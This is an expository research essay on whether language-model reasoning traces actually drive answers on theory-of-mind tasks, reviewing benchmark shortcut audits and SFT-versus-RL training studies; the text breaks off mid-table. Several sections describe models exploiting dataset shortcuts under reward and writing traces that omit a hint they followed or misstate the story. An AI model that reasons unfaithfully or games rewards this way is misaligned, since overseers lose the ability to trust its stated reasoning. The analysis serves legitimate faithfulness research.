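# Do reasoning traces rely on the cues they mention? Evidence from social-reasoning tasks

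## What it means for a reasoning trace to rely on a cue

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, know, want or feel. Developmental psychologists test it with false-belief tasks, short stories in which a character misses something the listener knows and so holds a false belief. In the best-known one, the Sally-Anne experiment, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and while she is away Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) reports that most children under three say the box, and that by five most children can reason about other people's beliefs. Experimenters usually add two control questions, where the marble is now and where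 it was at the beginning, to catch children who got the belief question right by luck.

A question about what Sally believes is first-order. A second-order question is about what one character thinks another believes, and children find it harder. In the standard example, John and Mary meet an ice-cream man in the park, who tells them he will stay there all afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then tells John that he is moving to the church, and on his way there he runs into Mary and tells her too. Children are asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The correct answer is the park, because John doesn't know that the man told Mary he was moving. Six- and seven-year-olds can answer this correctly.

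Researchers now give language models the same sort of story, and the models often answer well, but researchers disagree about what this shows. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the disagreement to people conflating whether a model gives the same answers as humans with whether it computes them in the same way. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot passes the mirror test, a standard check of whether an animal recognises its own reflection, without recognising anything. Similarly, a model that says Sally will look in the basket may have kept track of what she saw, or it may have applied a simpler rule that happens to give the same answer.

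A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before its final answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model may write one because the user told it to think step by step, or because its training rewarded or demonstrated step-by-step reasoning. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used reward to train models on theory-of-mind questions. The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A simple program then gives one point for using the markers and one point for a correct answer, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score doesn't depend on what the reasoning says. If a model trained this way writes that Sally was out of the room, we have to test whether that fact helped it answer, and whether writing the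 sentence played any part. The model may have mentioned the fact because it was useful, since no one asked it to, but the mention alone doesn't show this.

### Two stories

Both examples below come from the study by Zhong and colleagues, who took them from OpenToM, a collection of 696 stories that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built to test language models. Each story has two main characters, a mover who does something with an object and an observer who may or may not see it happen. The text makes clear whether the observer noticed but doesn't state what the observer thinks about it, so a model can't simply copy the answer from the text.

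In the first story, Sophie and Frank find an onion in a box in the sunroom. Sophie leaves, and Frank then moves the onion to a more prominent spot. The question is whether Sophie thinks the onion is still in its initial location at the end. The right answer is yes, because she saw it in the box and didn't see Frank move it.

The decisive facts here are state changes, meaning events that alter where something is or who has seen it. It pays to be careful about which of them decides what. There are four combinations (Sophie leaves or stays to watch, Frank moves the onion or doesn't), and only one of them, in which Sophie stays and Frank moves the onion, makes the right answer no. Delete Frank's move from the original story and the right answer is still yes, for the duller reason that the onion really is in the box. A model that ignores this deletion has made no mistake. To find out whether a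 model's answer depends on who saw what, one has to keep the move and change Sophie's whereabouts. The cue to follow in this story is therefore Sophie's leaving before the move. ("Cue" means any piece of the input that could influence the answer, whether or not it should.)

The other story depends on a keyword, a word whose replacement changes the right answer. Matthew loves bananas and wants easy access to them, but Grant moves the banana away from him. The question is whether Matthew's attitude to this is positive, neutral or negative. It is presumably negative, but if "loves" were replaced with "hates", "negative" would no longer be the obvious choice. Most of the remaining text is about what Grant does and is there to distract.

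Xu and colleagues give an exact account of which cues ought to matter for questions like the one about Matthew. The observer knows two relevant things, his own preference and what the mover did, so the right answer is

$$att^{*} = \operatorname{argmax}_{att}\ \Pr(att \mid do(act),\ pref_{obs})$$

where $do(act)$ means that one takes the action as simply having happened, cut off from whatever led the mover to it. The mover's personality and intentions don't appear in the formula. They do appear in the stories, though, and a considerate mover may still do something that the observer dislikes. In their illustration considerate Amy thinks that Sam hates rubber ducks and removes the duck to her own backpack. Sam, as it happens, loves rubber ducks.

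Models of the time made this mistake. When GPT-4-Turbo mistook a positive attitude for a negative one, the mover had an inconsiderate or negativistic personality in more than 95% of cases. Two of the three possible personalities count as a match, so chance alone would give about two thirds if the personalities were evenly spread. But the figure is a correlation among errors, and no one edited the personality to see whether the answer changed. A word such as "inconsiderate" can thus be a cue that influences the answer when it shouldn't.

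### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a model reads the onion story, writes that Sophie left before Frank moved the onion and so still thinks it is in the box, and answers yes. It seems fair to say that the model relied on Sophie's leaving. But that could mean any of these:

1. **The trace mentions the cue.** The text says that Sophie left.
2. **The answer depends on the cue.** If Sophie had stayed and watched, the model would have answered no.
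3. **The trace depends on the cue.** If Sophie had stayed and watched, the model would have written something different.
4. **The answer depends on the trace.** If the trace had said that Sophie watched the move, with the story left as it was, the model would have answered no.

You can check whether a trace mentions a cue by reading it. The other three are claims about what would have happened otherwise, and testing each one requires changing something and rerunning the model. None of the four implies any other, as some variations on the onion story show.

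A reasoning trace can mention a cue that the model's answer doesn't depend on. For example, if a model says yes to every question about initial locations, its trace may describe Sophie's departure in detail, but its answer would be the same if she had never left.

The trace may instead contain only a remark that one should consider what Sophie knows about the onion, worded identically in both versions of the story, while the answer correctly switches from yes to no. The answer then depends on the cue, but the trace neither mentions the cue nor depends on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) starts from a failure of this type, in which a model changes its answer to match a misleading hint added to the prompt, while its reasoning stays almost the same and does not mention the hint.

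Mentioning a cue is different from depending on it, even within the trace. Because a model is familiar with such stories, it might write that Sophie left the room in a version where she stays. It might also write "she would look in the box" when she leaves and "she knows it has moved" when she stays, which shows that the trace responds to her leaving although it never mentions that she left.

A model may also use the cue twice, once to write the trace and again to produce the answer. If we change the story so that Sophie stays, both the trace and the answer change correctly. But if we keep the original story and swap in a trace that says she watched, the model still answers yes. Both the trace and the answer depend on Sophie's leaving, but the answer doesn't depend on the trace. The model's transcripts look exemplary and don't reveal this.

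A model's answer does not always follow from its trace. Zhong and colleagues reviewed their trained model's mistakes by hand and found that in about 15% of them the model had reasoned correctly and then picked the wrong option. Barez and colleagues describe the opposite, in which a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later continues with the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. These observations don't prove that the answer is independent of the trace in general, since a model can follow its trace on most questions and depart from it on a few.

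The reverse pattern is also possible. A model could learn a stock line, such as "she didn't see the move, so she thinks it is where it was", and write it for every story that includes an object and a departure. If the model then bases its answer on that line, editing the line will change the answer, but editing the story while keeping the object and the departure will change neither.

Even if separate tests show that the trace depends on the cue and that the answer depends on the trace, it doesn't follow that the cue affects the answer through the trace. Suppose the trace contains two sentences, one saying that Sophie left and one saying that the onion started out in the box, and the model takes its answer from the sentence about the box. Changing whether Sophie leaves in the story then changes the trace, and changing the sentence about the box changes the answer, but changing whether Sophie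 leaves has no effect on the answer.

### Through the trace or around it

A diagram of this process has three points: the prompt $P$, which contains the story and the question; the trace $C$; and the answer $A$. One arrow runs from $P$ to $C$, because the model reads the story before it writes its reasoning, and another from $C$ to $A$, because it writes its reasoning before it answers. *FACT-E* (2026), a proposal for scoring chains of thought, draws the same chain and treats the trace as a mediator that transmits the question's influence to the answer.

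But there may also be an arrow directly from $P$ to $A$. An ordinary language model has both the story and the trace in its context when it produces its answer. *CASE* (2026), a method for training more faithful reasoning, writes this answering step as $p(y \mid z, x)$, where $z$ is the instruction, $x$ the trace and $y$ the answer. A model with no direct path would answer from the trace alone, according to $p(y \mid x)$. *CASE* presents this as ideal but hard to achieve with reasoning in natural language.

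Mediation means that a cue influences the answer through the written reasoning rather than directly from the story. It can be partial. For example, Sophie's leaving might push the model slightly towards "yes" through the sentence in the trace that records it, and much more through the story itself.

Jia and colleagues turn the diagram into three requirements for a faithful trace. A trace has *sufficiency* if knowing it leaves little doubt about the answer:

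$$H(A \mid C)\ \text{is low}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes/no question it runs from 0 bits, when the trace settles the answer, to 1 bit, when the trace leaves both answers equally likely. *Completeness* means that once one knows the trace, the prompt has next to nothing to add about the answer:

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

The quantity on the left is the conditional mutual information $H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C)$, which is how much the prompt reduces uncertainty about the answer once the trace is known. If it is large, something in the prompt affects the answer without showing up in the trace. *Necessity* requires that $A$ depend causally on $C$, so that disturbing the trace changes the answer, and it has no similar formula.

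Some hypothetical models illustrate the differences. Suppose two versions of the onion story come up equally often, one in which Sophie leaves and one in which she stays to watch.

| How the model behaves | $H(A \mid C)$ | $I(P; A \mid C)$ | Does editing the trace change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the same vague trace both times and answers correctly from the story | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |
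| Writes whether Sophie saw the move and answers from what it wrote | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Writes whether Sophie saw the move and answers from the story | 0 | 0 | No |
| Tosses a coin for the answer, whatever the trace | 1 bit | 0 | No |

The models in the two middle rows produce the same transcripts, and both satisfy sufficiency and completeness perfectly, but only one model's answer depends on its trace. Jia and colleagues therefore insist that no number of transcripts can establish necessity, and that someone has to change the trace and see what happens to the answer. The coin-tossing model shows that completeness can hold trivially, since a prompt can't add information about an answer that nothing determines. Necessity doesn't guarantee completeness either. If inserting a plain statement about what Sophie saw into the top-row model's trace would make it answer accordingly, then its answer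 depends on its trace, even though the trace it actually writes leaves out the fact that matters.

Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, which is right for necessity but slightly too strong for the other two. Because entropy can't be negative, $I(P; A \mid C)$ can never exceed $H(A \mid C)$. So if a trace fully determines the model's answer, the prompt provides no further information about it. This hardly matters in their measurements, because they estimate sufficiency with a separate model that reads the trace, and what that model can infer from the trace may differ from what the trace shows about the model that wrote it.

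All three properties concern the prompt as a whole, not specific cues such as Sophie's leaving or the word "loves". A trace could have all three even if the model applied a crude rule and the trace stated it openly, as in "the character left the room, therefore yes". This rule gives the right answer to the onion story without taking into account what Sophie believes. It would fail on another story in the same study, in which a character steps out and comes back in time to see the object move.

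### Three things that go by the name of faithfulness

A reasoning trace is causally faithful if the factors it presents as reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues give four conditions for this. Each step should be causally relevant, which it is not if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion should depend causally on the reasoning, the trace should disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning should be sound. They are inconsistent about soundness, saying that it is not strictly required but then calling all four conditions jointly necessary. Soundness is better left out here, because bad reasoning can still be what produced the answer. Suppose a model writes that the onion is now in a more prominent spot, so Sophie must know about it, and answers "no". If that thought led to the answer, the trace is causally faithful even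 though the reasoning is bad, and a researcher who wants to know why the model fails needs such traces. A faithful trace also doesn't have to spell out every internal computation. Barez and colleagues ask that it get the causally important parts right.

A trace is accurate to the story if it adds nothing that isn't in the input. Zhong and colleagues call this "faithfulness" and have other language models grade traces for it, but it has little to do with what caused the answer. A trace can correctly report Sophie's exit and Frank's move even if the model would have given the same answer anyway. One model that they trained on a dataset full of shortcuts (rules that give the right answer without tracking anyone's mental state) wrote so little that it made nothing up, and it scored 9.8 out of 10 for this kind of faithfulness but 1.0 for logical consistency.

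Confusingly, Xu and colleagues call a model unfaithful when it contradicts itself across two questions. For example, the model might deny that Sam thinks the duck has moved, then name a new place where Sam thinks it is. This is inconsistency between answers, and we can detect it from the answers alone, without a reasoning trace.

Plausibility is how convincing a trace is to a human reader, regardless of what produced the answer. The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness goes back to work on earlier kinds of explanation. Most later papers use the version in Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argue that people shouldn't judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because people who need an explanation don't already know how the model reached its decision and can only report whether the explanation sounds right. Comparing a model's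 explanation with reasons that humans have marked as correct has a similar problem, since it measures agreement with what people think the model *should* have done.

Their best example is an imaginary system that explains its decisions by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when its decision is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would do better at their task. The explanations would therefore be useful, but they would be unfaithful because the highlighting would reflect nothing about how the system decides.

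The decisive facts in the onion and banana stories are easy for a person to spot, so a trace that names them will sound right to nearly everyone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, conclude that surface correspondence can't reliably show faithfulness and that causal tests are needed. But the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that no one can observe a model's decision process directly. Every method, causal tests included, is therefore a proxy that rests on its own assumptions, and different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg think faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. They expect any explanation to be unfaithful in some cases, and think it more useful to ask on which tasks and inputs it is faithful enough to use.

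### The grounding claim

Zhong and colleagues compared reinforcement fine-tuning with a written trace, which they call Thinking-RFT, against the same training without a trace and against supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone. Thinking-RFT performed best overall. They attribute this to the method "learning to ground its reasoning on anchor cues (keywords/state changes)" that correspond to causal factors, and they conclude that the trained models ground their chains of thought in causal anchors "rather than superficial cues".

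The word "causal" can mean two things here. Zhong and colleagues call two sentences in the banana story "causal hinge" sentences, the one about Matthew's love of bananas and the one about the banana's removal, because the correct label depends on them. That dependence is a property of the story, whether or not a model reads it. Whether those sentences cause the *model's* answer, and whether they do so through the trace, are separate questions.

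"Grounding" can also be read in several ways. On the weakest reading, it means that the trained model's traces mention the right sentences, which we could confirm by reading a sample of traces. But Zhong and colleagues need a stronger reading, because they use grounding to explain why training with a trace works. They have to claim that when the keyword or event that determines the right answer is changed, the trained model's reasoning changes with it, that its answer changes because its reasoning did, and that both happen more reliably than before the training.

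## Benchmark audits and training comparisons

A model does not need to work out what a character saw if a crude rule earns the same score. Its answers can then be right whether its trace is careful, empty or wrong. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people are in a TV room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves first. Mila moves the tomato to a blue bathtub and leaves, Benjamin leaves, Gracie moves it to a red bucket and leaves, and William puts it back in the envelope and leaves. Later, Benjamin privately tells Ella that the tomato is in the bathtub. The model must say where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is.

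The correct answer is the red envelope, because the tomato was there when Ella left and neither Gracie nor William knows about the private conversation. The tomato is also really there, so a model that ignored beliefs altogether could still answer correctly. After reinforcement learning on stories like this one, a model with half a billion parameters gave the correct answer, but its whole trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions. The same model answered 85.8% of such fourth-order questions correctly, up from 23.8% before training.

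### Eight datasets and their shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues trained a model on Hi-ToM, a set of template-generated stories like the one about the tomato. They became suspicious when it got more than 95% of third- and fourth-order questions right, but only 89.5% of first- and second-order ones. They found a rule that explains this: answer with the place where the object was when the outermost character in the question left. They don't make clear which name counts as outermost. In the tomato story, the rule gives the right answer if the outermost character is Ella, the last name in the question, but gives the red bucket if it is Gracie, the first.

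A more exact rule follows if we assume that everyone starts in the room, sees everything until they leave, and learns nothing afterwards. The answer to a question about nested beliefs, however many levels it has, is then where the object was when the first of the named characters left, because that character doesn't know about later moves. The tomato question names four of the five characters. If question writers pick names at random, the first person to leave is among them 80% of the time. So a model could ignore the names, always answer with the object's place at the first exit, and still get at least 80% of fourth-order questions right, even though people find these the hardest. For third-, second- and first-order questions, the figure falls to 60%, 40% and 20%.

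Zhong and colleagues then audited eight datasets. They gave a language model a small sample of questions with their answers, balanced across question types, and asked it to propose shortcut rules. They turned each rule $h_k$ into a few lines of code and measured its accuracy $A(h_k)$ on other questions from the dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if

$$A(h_k) - \max(1/K,\ A_{\text{majority}}) \geq 0.2$$

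where $1/K$ is the accuracy of guessing among $K$ options and $A_{\text{majority}}$ that of always giving the most common answer. The improvement also had to be statistically significant, with $p$ below 0.05. They ran the search three times.

The researchers separately checked whether the wording gave away the answer. For each surface feature $Z$, such as the length of an answer option or its word overlap with the story, they computed the mutual information $I(Z;Y)$ with the correctness label $Y$, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about which option is correct. They divided this by the entropy of $Y$ to get a score between 0 and 1, averaged the scores over all features, and flagged a dataset if the average reached 0.15.

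Four of the eight datasets failed the audit:

| Dataset | Rules | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's place when the outermost character left | 95% overall, 99% at third and fourth order |
| ExploreToM | For "which room" questions, name the only or most prominent room; for containers, name the last one mentioned | 87%, or 91% with an extra rule for questions about the beginning |
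| ToMi | If the question says "really" or "now", give the final container; if it says "beginning", give the first | 75% |
| FANToM | Say that a person knows something if their name appears in the excerpt; reject any option saying that the text "does not provide" the information | 86% of the questions the rules apply to |

On these datasets the rules beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by more than ten points.

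Some of these "shortcuts" are the right way to answer. The ToMi questions with "really" and "beginning" are the control questions that psychologists ask after the Sally-Anne story, and they have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Explore Theory-of-Mind* that ExploreToM also includes questions about where things are or were. They call a question "interesting" only if its answer would change if it were asked about a different character, and a question about rooms in a story with one room can't meet that standard. The audit mixes belief questions that can be answered with a shortcut and questions that never tested belief. This matters in training, where a model gets the same reward for both, but makes little difference to an evaluation that scores them separately. Sclar and colleagues found that fine-tuning improves theory of mind only if the data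 require theory of mind and not just state tracking.

Passing the audit is also weaker evidence than failing it. Zhong and colleagues concede that undiscovered shortcuts may remain. On yes/no questions with balanced answers, a rule can be right 69% of the time and still fall below the threshold. Averaging can also hide wording that strongly gives away the answer. If one feature scores 0.6 and the other four score zero, the average is 0.12 and the dataset passes.

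Researchers can also write questions on which known shortcuts fail. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses items that mention two colours, so that a model can't pass by repeating the only colour in the text, and randomises the order of the clauses, so that repeating the last colour doesn't help either. A model with three billion parameters scored 0.94 on a one-colour version of the second-order items but 0.28 on the two-colour version, where guessing between the colours would give 0.50.

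### What the remaining datasets test

The datasets that passed are OpenToM, the source of the onion and banana stories; ToMATO, which consists of conversations; and MMToM and MuMA-ToM, which combine text with video. Zhong and colleagues observe that questions that only require tracking who was where are prone to shortcuts, while questions about intentions require further reasoning and are much more robust.

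*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models lose accuracy on MMToM and MuMA-ToM mostly because they parse stories and track states unreliably. In the study, a language model translated each story into a formal list of starting facts and actions. An ordinary program then carried out the actions, skipping any that were impossible, and recorded the state after each one. The language model answered the question from this record. With GPT-4o, this method raised accuracy from 61.4% to 88.3% on MMToM, where humans scored 82.5%, and from 41.8% to 88.8% on MuMA-ToM, where humans scored 93.5%.

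Surprisingly, the better tracking provided by the program helped GPT-4o most on MMToM's goal questions, which supposedly need more than tracking. Accuracy on these rose from 43.5% without the program to 85.7% with it, while accuracy on belief questions rose from 85.3% to 91.0%.

I don't think this shows that MMToM has a shortcut in the audit's sense, since a program that simulates the whole story is much more complex than a one-line rule. The record also lists who has seen each object and heard each remark, which many people would count as part of tracking beliefs. But it does mean that a model could improve a lot on these datasets by following events more carefully, without getting any better at reasoning about minds. Its reasoning might then be grounded in state changes, but the higher score would be only weak evidence of theory of mind.

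### Training on the datasets that passed

Zhong and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they used answers without worked-out reasoning, because someone would have had to write the reasoning and they wanted the methods to have the same supervision.

In Thinking-RFT, the model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. No-Thinking-RFT used the same procedure, but the prompt asked for the answer alone and only a correct answer earned a point. This third method is needed because SFT and Thinking-RFT differ in both the learning algorithm and the presence of a trace.

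The table below shows the 7B model's percentage accuracy on OpenToM. The first two columns cover questions about locations and their consequences, and the third covers questions like the one about Matthew's attitude.

| Training | First-order | Second-order | Attitude | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 50.7 | 45.7 | 36 | 46.4 |
| SFT | 95.0 | 77.3 | 65 | 83.1 |
| No-Thinking-RFT | 92.7 | 79.0 | 36 | 78.7 |
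| Thinking-RFT | 95.0 | 87.7 | 76 | 89.1 |

Thinking-RFT has no advantage over SFT on first-order questions, but it scores 10.3 points higher on second-order questions and 11 points higher on attitudes. The largest difference is on second-order questions that ask for an object's exact location, where accuracy rises from 68% to 85%. The three methods rank in the same order overall with the 3B model, at 83.0% for Thinking-RFT, 77.4% for SFT and 60.1% for No-Thinking-RFT.

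The differences on ToMATO are smaller, with Thinking-RFT at 90.0%, SFT at 87.9% and No-Thinking-RFT at 87.1%. On the two video datasets, Thinking-RFT averaged 82.2% and SFT 74.8%, a gain of 7.45 points. The paper's text gives this gain as 10.55 points, which doesn't match its table. No-Thinking-RFT was not run on video.

Several experiments tested whether the training carried over to new question types, story settings and datasets. After training on first-order questions only, the Thinking-RFT model got 74.3% of OpenToM's second-order questions right and the SFT model 65.3%. On ToMATO the figures were 84.8% and 81.7%. When Zhong and colleagues moved MMToM's stories from an apartment to places such as outer space or a medieval castle, the SFT model's accuracy fell 7.3 points on average and the Thinking-RFT model's fell 2.4. When they trained on OpenToM and tested on other datasets, Thinking-RFT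 raised accuracy on ToMATO from 67.5% to 70.4%, while SFT lowered it to 56.8%. On ExploreToM, Thinking-RFT raised it from 62.0% to 71.0%, and SFT raised it to 63.5%.

I put little weight on the ExploreToM result because the audit showed that a few rules solve 91% of that dataset. The first-to-second-order results are better evidence that Thinking-RFT teaches something more general than label-only SFT does. But none of these transfer experiments included No-Thinking-RFT, so they can't separate the effect of the trace from that of the reinforcement learning.

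### Training on data with shortcuts

To test how shortcuts affect training, Zhong and colleagues trained the same models on ExploreToM and tested them on Hi-ToM. All six trained models scored 93–97% on ExploreToM, but they did worse on Hi-ToM than before this training. The 3B models fell from 38.5% to 31–33%, and the 7B models from 43.6% to 34–36%. Training a model to write a trace made almost no difference.

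Zhong and colleagues also point out that the ranking of the methods at 7B was the reverse of the one on OpenToM, with No-Thinking-RFT at 96.1%, SFT at 95.8% and Thinking-RFT at 94.3%. These differences are small and close to the ceiling, and SFT came first at 3B, so the drop on Hi-ToM is much more convincing.

Sclar and colleagues had reported an apparently opposite result, that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1 8B on ExploreToM improved its accuracy on ToMi by 27 points. But ToMi also failed the audit, and naming the first or last container correctly answers many questions in both datasets. The improvement could come from real skill or from learning this shortcut.

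Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B on 3,200 questions, 2,000 of them in the style of Hi-ToM and 1,200 from ExploreToM. They left out ExploreToM's yes/no questions because "yes" was the right answer far more often than "no". They compared reinforcement learning with a trace to SFT on the answers, and SFT usually did as well or better. With the standard 7B model, SFT scored 87.3% on Hi-ToM, compared with 83.3% for reinforcement learning. On ToMi, which was not in the training data, SFT scored 80.9% and reinforcement learning scored 74.0%.

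Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made reasoning traces much shorter in models with 3B parameters or fewer. The 1.5B model's traces shrank by 88.4% while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. The 7B models kept writing long traces, and Lu and colleagues judge, partly from another language model's grades, that these models learned to track beliefs explicitly.

One of their examples shows that a model can answer correctly even when its trace misstates the story. A pumpkin is in a basket. Ava leaves the room, and Emily moves the pumpkin to a bottle. When asked where Emily thinks Ava will search, the trained 3B model correctly answers the basket, but its trace includes the claim that there are "no other mentions of its relocation", although the move is explicit in the story. The larger model wrongly answers the bottle, which is consistent with its trace, where Ava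 leaves after the move.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, were more pessimistic. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7B Qwen2.5 model on each of the seven combinations of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, then tested the resulting models on OpenToM. The untrained model scored 59.2% with step-by-step reasoning, and the trained ones scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. Training on FANToM raised accuracy on its yes/no belief questions from 27.0% to 91.5%, but didn't help the model list which characters knew something in the same conversations. Sarangi and Salam didn't compare the trained models with SFT models or analyse the traces.

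Their results on Hi-ToM look very much like those of a model that has learned a shortcut. After training on first- to third-order questions, the model got 73.3% of first-order questions right and 94.2% of fourth-order ones, which it had never trained on. Training on fourth-order questions alone made it much worse at first-order ones. The table compares that model with the rule derived above, which ignores the names in the question and answers with the object's location at the first exit. All figures are percentages.

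| Question | Untrained model | Trained on fourth-order only | First-exit rule, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 65.8 | 35.0 | 20 |
| Second-order | 48.3 | 52.5 | 40 |
| Third-order | 29.2 | 73.3 | 60 |
| Fourth-order | 34.2 | 85.8 | 80 |

The model's scores rise much as the rule's do. The rule's exact figures would be somewhat higher than these minimums, because the object often doesn't move between one exit and the next. The similarity is suggestive at best, because the calculation ignores that Hi-ToM stories can run over several scenes and include private conversations, and Sarangi and Salam didn't test which rule their model had learned. They suspect that it exploited patterns in the templates that become more predictive at higher orders.

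Zhong and colleagues say that the choice of dataset largely explains why they found an advantage for Thinking-RFT and Lu and colleagues didn't. This explanation is well supported. Lu and colleagues, like Sarangi and Salam, trained only on datasets that failed the audit. When Sarangi and Salam trained a model only on ExploreToM, its Hi-ToM score also fell, from 44.4% to 37.1%. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar result with different data samples and a different algorithm.

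But the studies also differ in other ways, including the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Zhong and colleagues used $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for reinforcement learning and $10^{-6}$ for SFT. Lu and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for reinforcement learning and $10^{-5}$ for SFT. In each study, the method that did better had a learning rate twenty times the other's. This doesn't prove that either comparison was unfair, because the two methods may work best at different rates. And if Zhong and colleagues kept their rates for the ExploreToM runs, where SFT did slightly better, the rate can't explain everything. Still, nobody has shown that the studies would disagree if both methods were run at several rates on the same data.

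The results on OpenToM aren't directly comparable either. The 89.1% comes from a model trained on OpenToM, while Sarangi and Salam kept OpenToM out of training, so their failure to improve on it is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' success. I think dataset choice probably explains much of the difference, but a clean test would require using the same training recipe on each group of datasets and scoring every resulting model on the same held-out questions.

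### What the written reasoning adds

The comparison between Thinking-RFT and No-Thinking-RFT comes closest to isolating the effect of the trace. At 7B, Thinking-RFT scores 10.4 points higher on OpenToM and 2.9 points higher on ToMATO (given as 3.08 in the text), an average gain of just under 7 points. Writing out reasoning during training and testing therefore improved accuracy on these two datasets.

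More than half of the OpenToM difference comes from the attitude questions. Accuracy on them was 36% both before and after No-Thinking-RFT, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among positive, neutral and negative. Without these questions, the difference shrinks to 5.5 points. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some of the logical steps in theory-of-mind questions are hard to master without writing them out. That may be true, but SFT reached 65% on the attitude questions without any written reasoning.

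Another possible explanation is that the trace helps by making the model try more answers during training, whether or not the finished model reasons its way to them. The model learns from differences in score among its eight responses to a question, so it learns nothing if all eight give the same wrong answer. A model that writes a paragraph first will probably vary its answers more than one that goes straight to "neutral". One could test this explanation by making the trained Thinking-RFT model answer without a trace and measuring how much accuracy it loses.

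The benefit of written reasoning can disappear in other settings. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) trains without it by default, citing evidence that this can work better for classification, especially in small models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine existing models on theory-of-mind questions without further training. On ToMATO, one of the datasets that passed the audit, non-reasoning models outscored reasoning models from the same family in every comparison. Qwen3-8B scored 0.705 with its reasoning mode off and 0.648 with it on. On ToMBench, a broader test, the reasoning models did better.

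Gong and colleagues also found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 improved markedly on Hi-ToM when the multiple-choice options were removed. They conclude from the traces that the models had been looking for the best-fitting option instead of working out the answer. They also report that long traces are associated with wrong answers, but I'm less sure how to interpret this result. They capped responses at 2,048 tokens where they could, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM cluster around that length. In some of those cases, the model may have reached the limit before it could answer.

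Even when a trace clearly helps, an accuracy score can't show what the trace contributed to a particular answer. Suppose the Thinking-RFT model correctly labels Matthew's attitude as negative. It may have combined his love of bananas with Grant's taking one away. Or it may have learned that moving an object away from someone usually gets a negative label, and added the sentence about love because such sentences are common in its traces. Either process would earn the point on this question, and the two would give different answers only on a story in which Matthew hates bananas.

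## Scoring the written reasoning

Researchers can score the answer and the reasoning separately on a question like the one about Matthew. If a model's reasoning tends to be right when its answer is right and wrong when its answer is wrong, that suggests but does not prove that the answer came from the reasoning. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) conclude that it did for most of the models they tested.

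The dataset contains seven false-belief scenarios and up to ten altered versions of each, all written by hand. In one original scenario, Esther finds a paper bag that she can't see into. It contains sweets, but the label says "vegetables". She reads the label without opening the bag, so she should believe that it contains vegetables. One alteration makes the container transparent, so the character can see what is inside. A template generated 16 questions for every version, 1,088 in total. Only about two of the 16 test the false belief, and the rest are controls, such as asking what is really in the bag.

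The six models, all open and from 2023 and 2024, are Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Vicuna 33B, Yi 34B, Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX. Each model answered under two prompts, one for a direct answer and one for a list of what the protagonist believes after each sentence of the story, followed by the answer.

### Marking a list of beliefs

To mark these lists, Nickel and colleagues annotated every story with the protagonist's correct belief after each sentence. In one altered story, Esther finds a gift box. She doesn't know what is inside, but she can tell by shaking it that it holds small pieces, like chocolate truffles or licorice. She reads the attached card, which says that the box is from her parents and that they are sure she will like it. The sixth sentence says that she once told them chocolate truffles are the only sweets she enjoys. The seventh reveals that the box contains licorice, and in the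 eighth Esther doesn't open it. The annotated belief is "unknown" after the first five sentences and "chocolate truffles" after the last three.

A model's list passes if it is what the paper calls a "proper subsequence" of the annotation. A program compares the two lists entry by entry. If the current entries match, it moves forward in both lists. If they don't, it can skip the annotated entry only if that entry repeats the one before it; otherwise, the list fails. Every entry in the model's list must have a match, and both lists must end on the same belief. If a story allows more than one reading, the list only has to fit one of the valid sequences.

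Here is how some possible lists for the gift-box story would fare:

| The model's list | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (5 times), truffles (3 times) | Pass | It matches the annotation exactly |
| Unknown, truffles | Pass | It leaves out only repeats |
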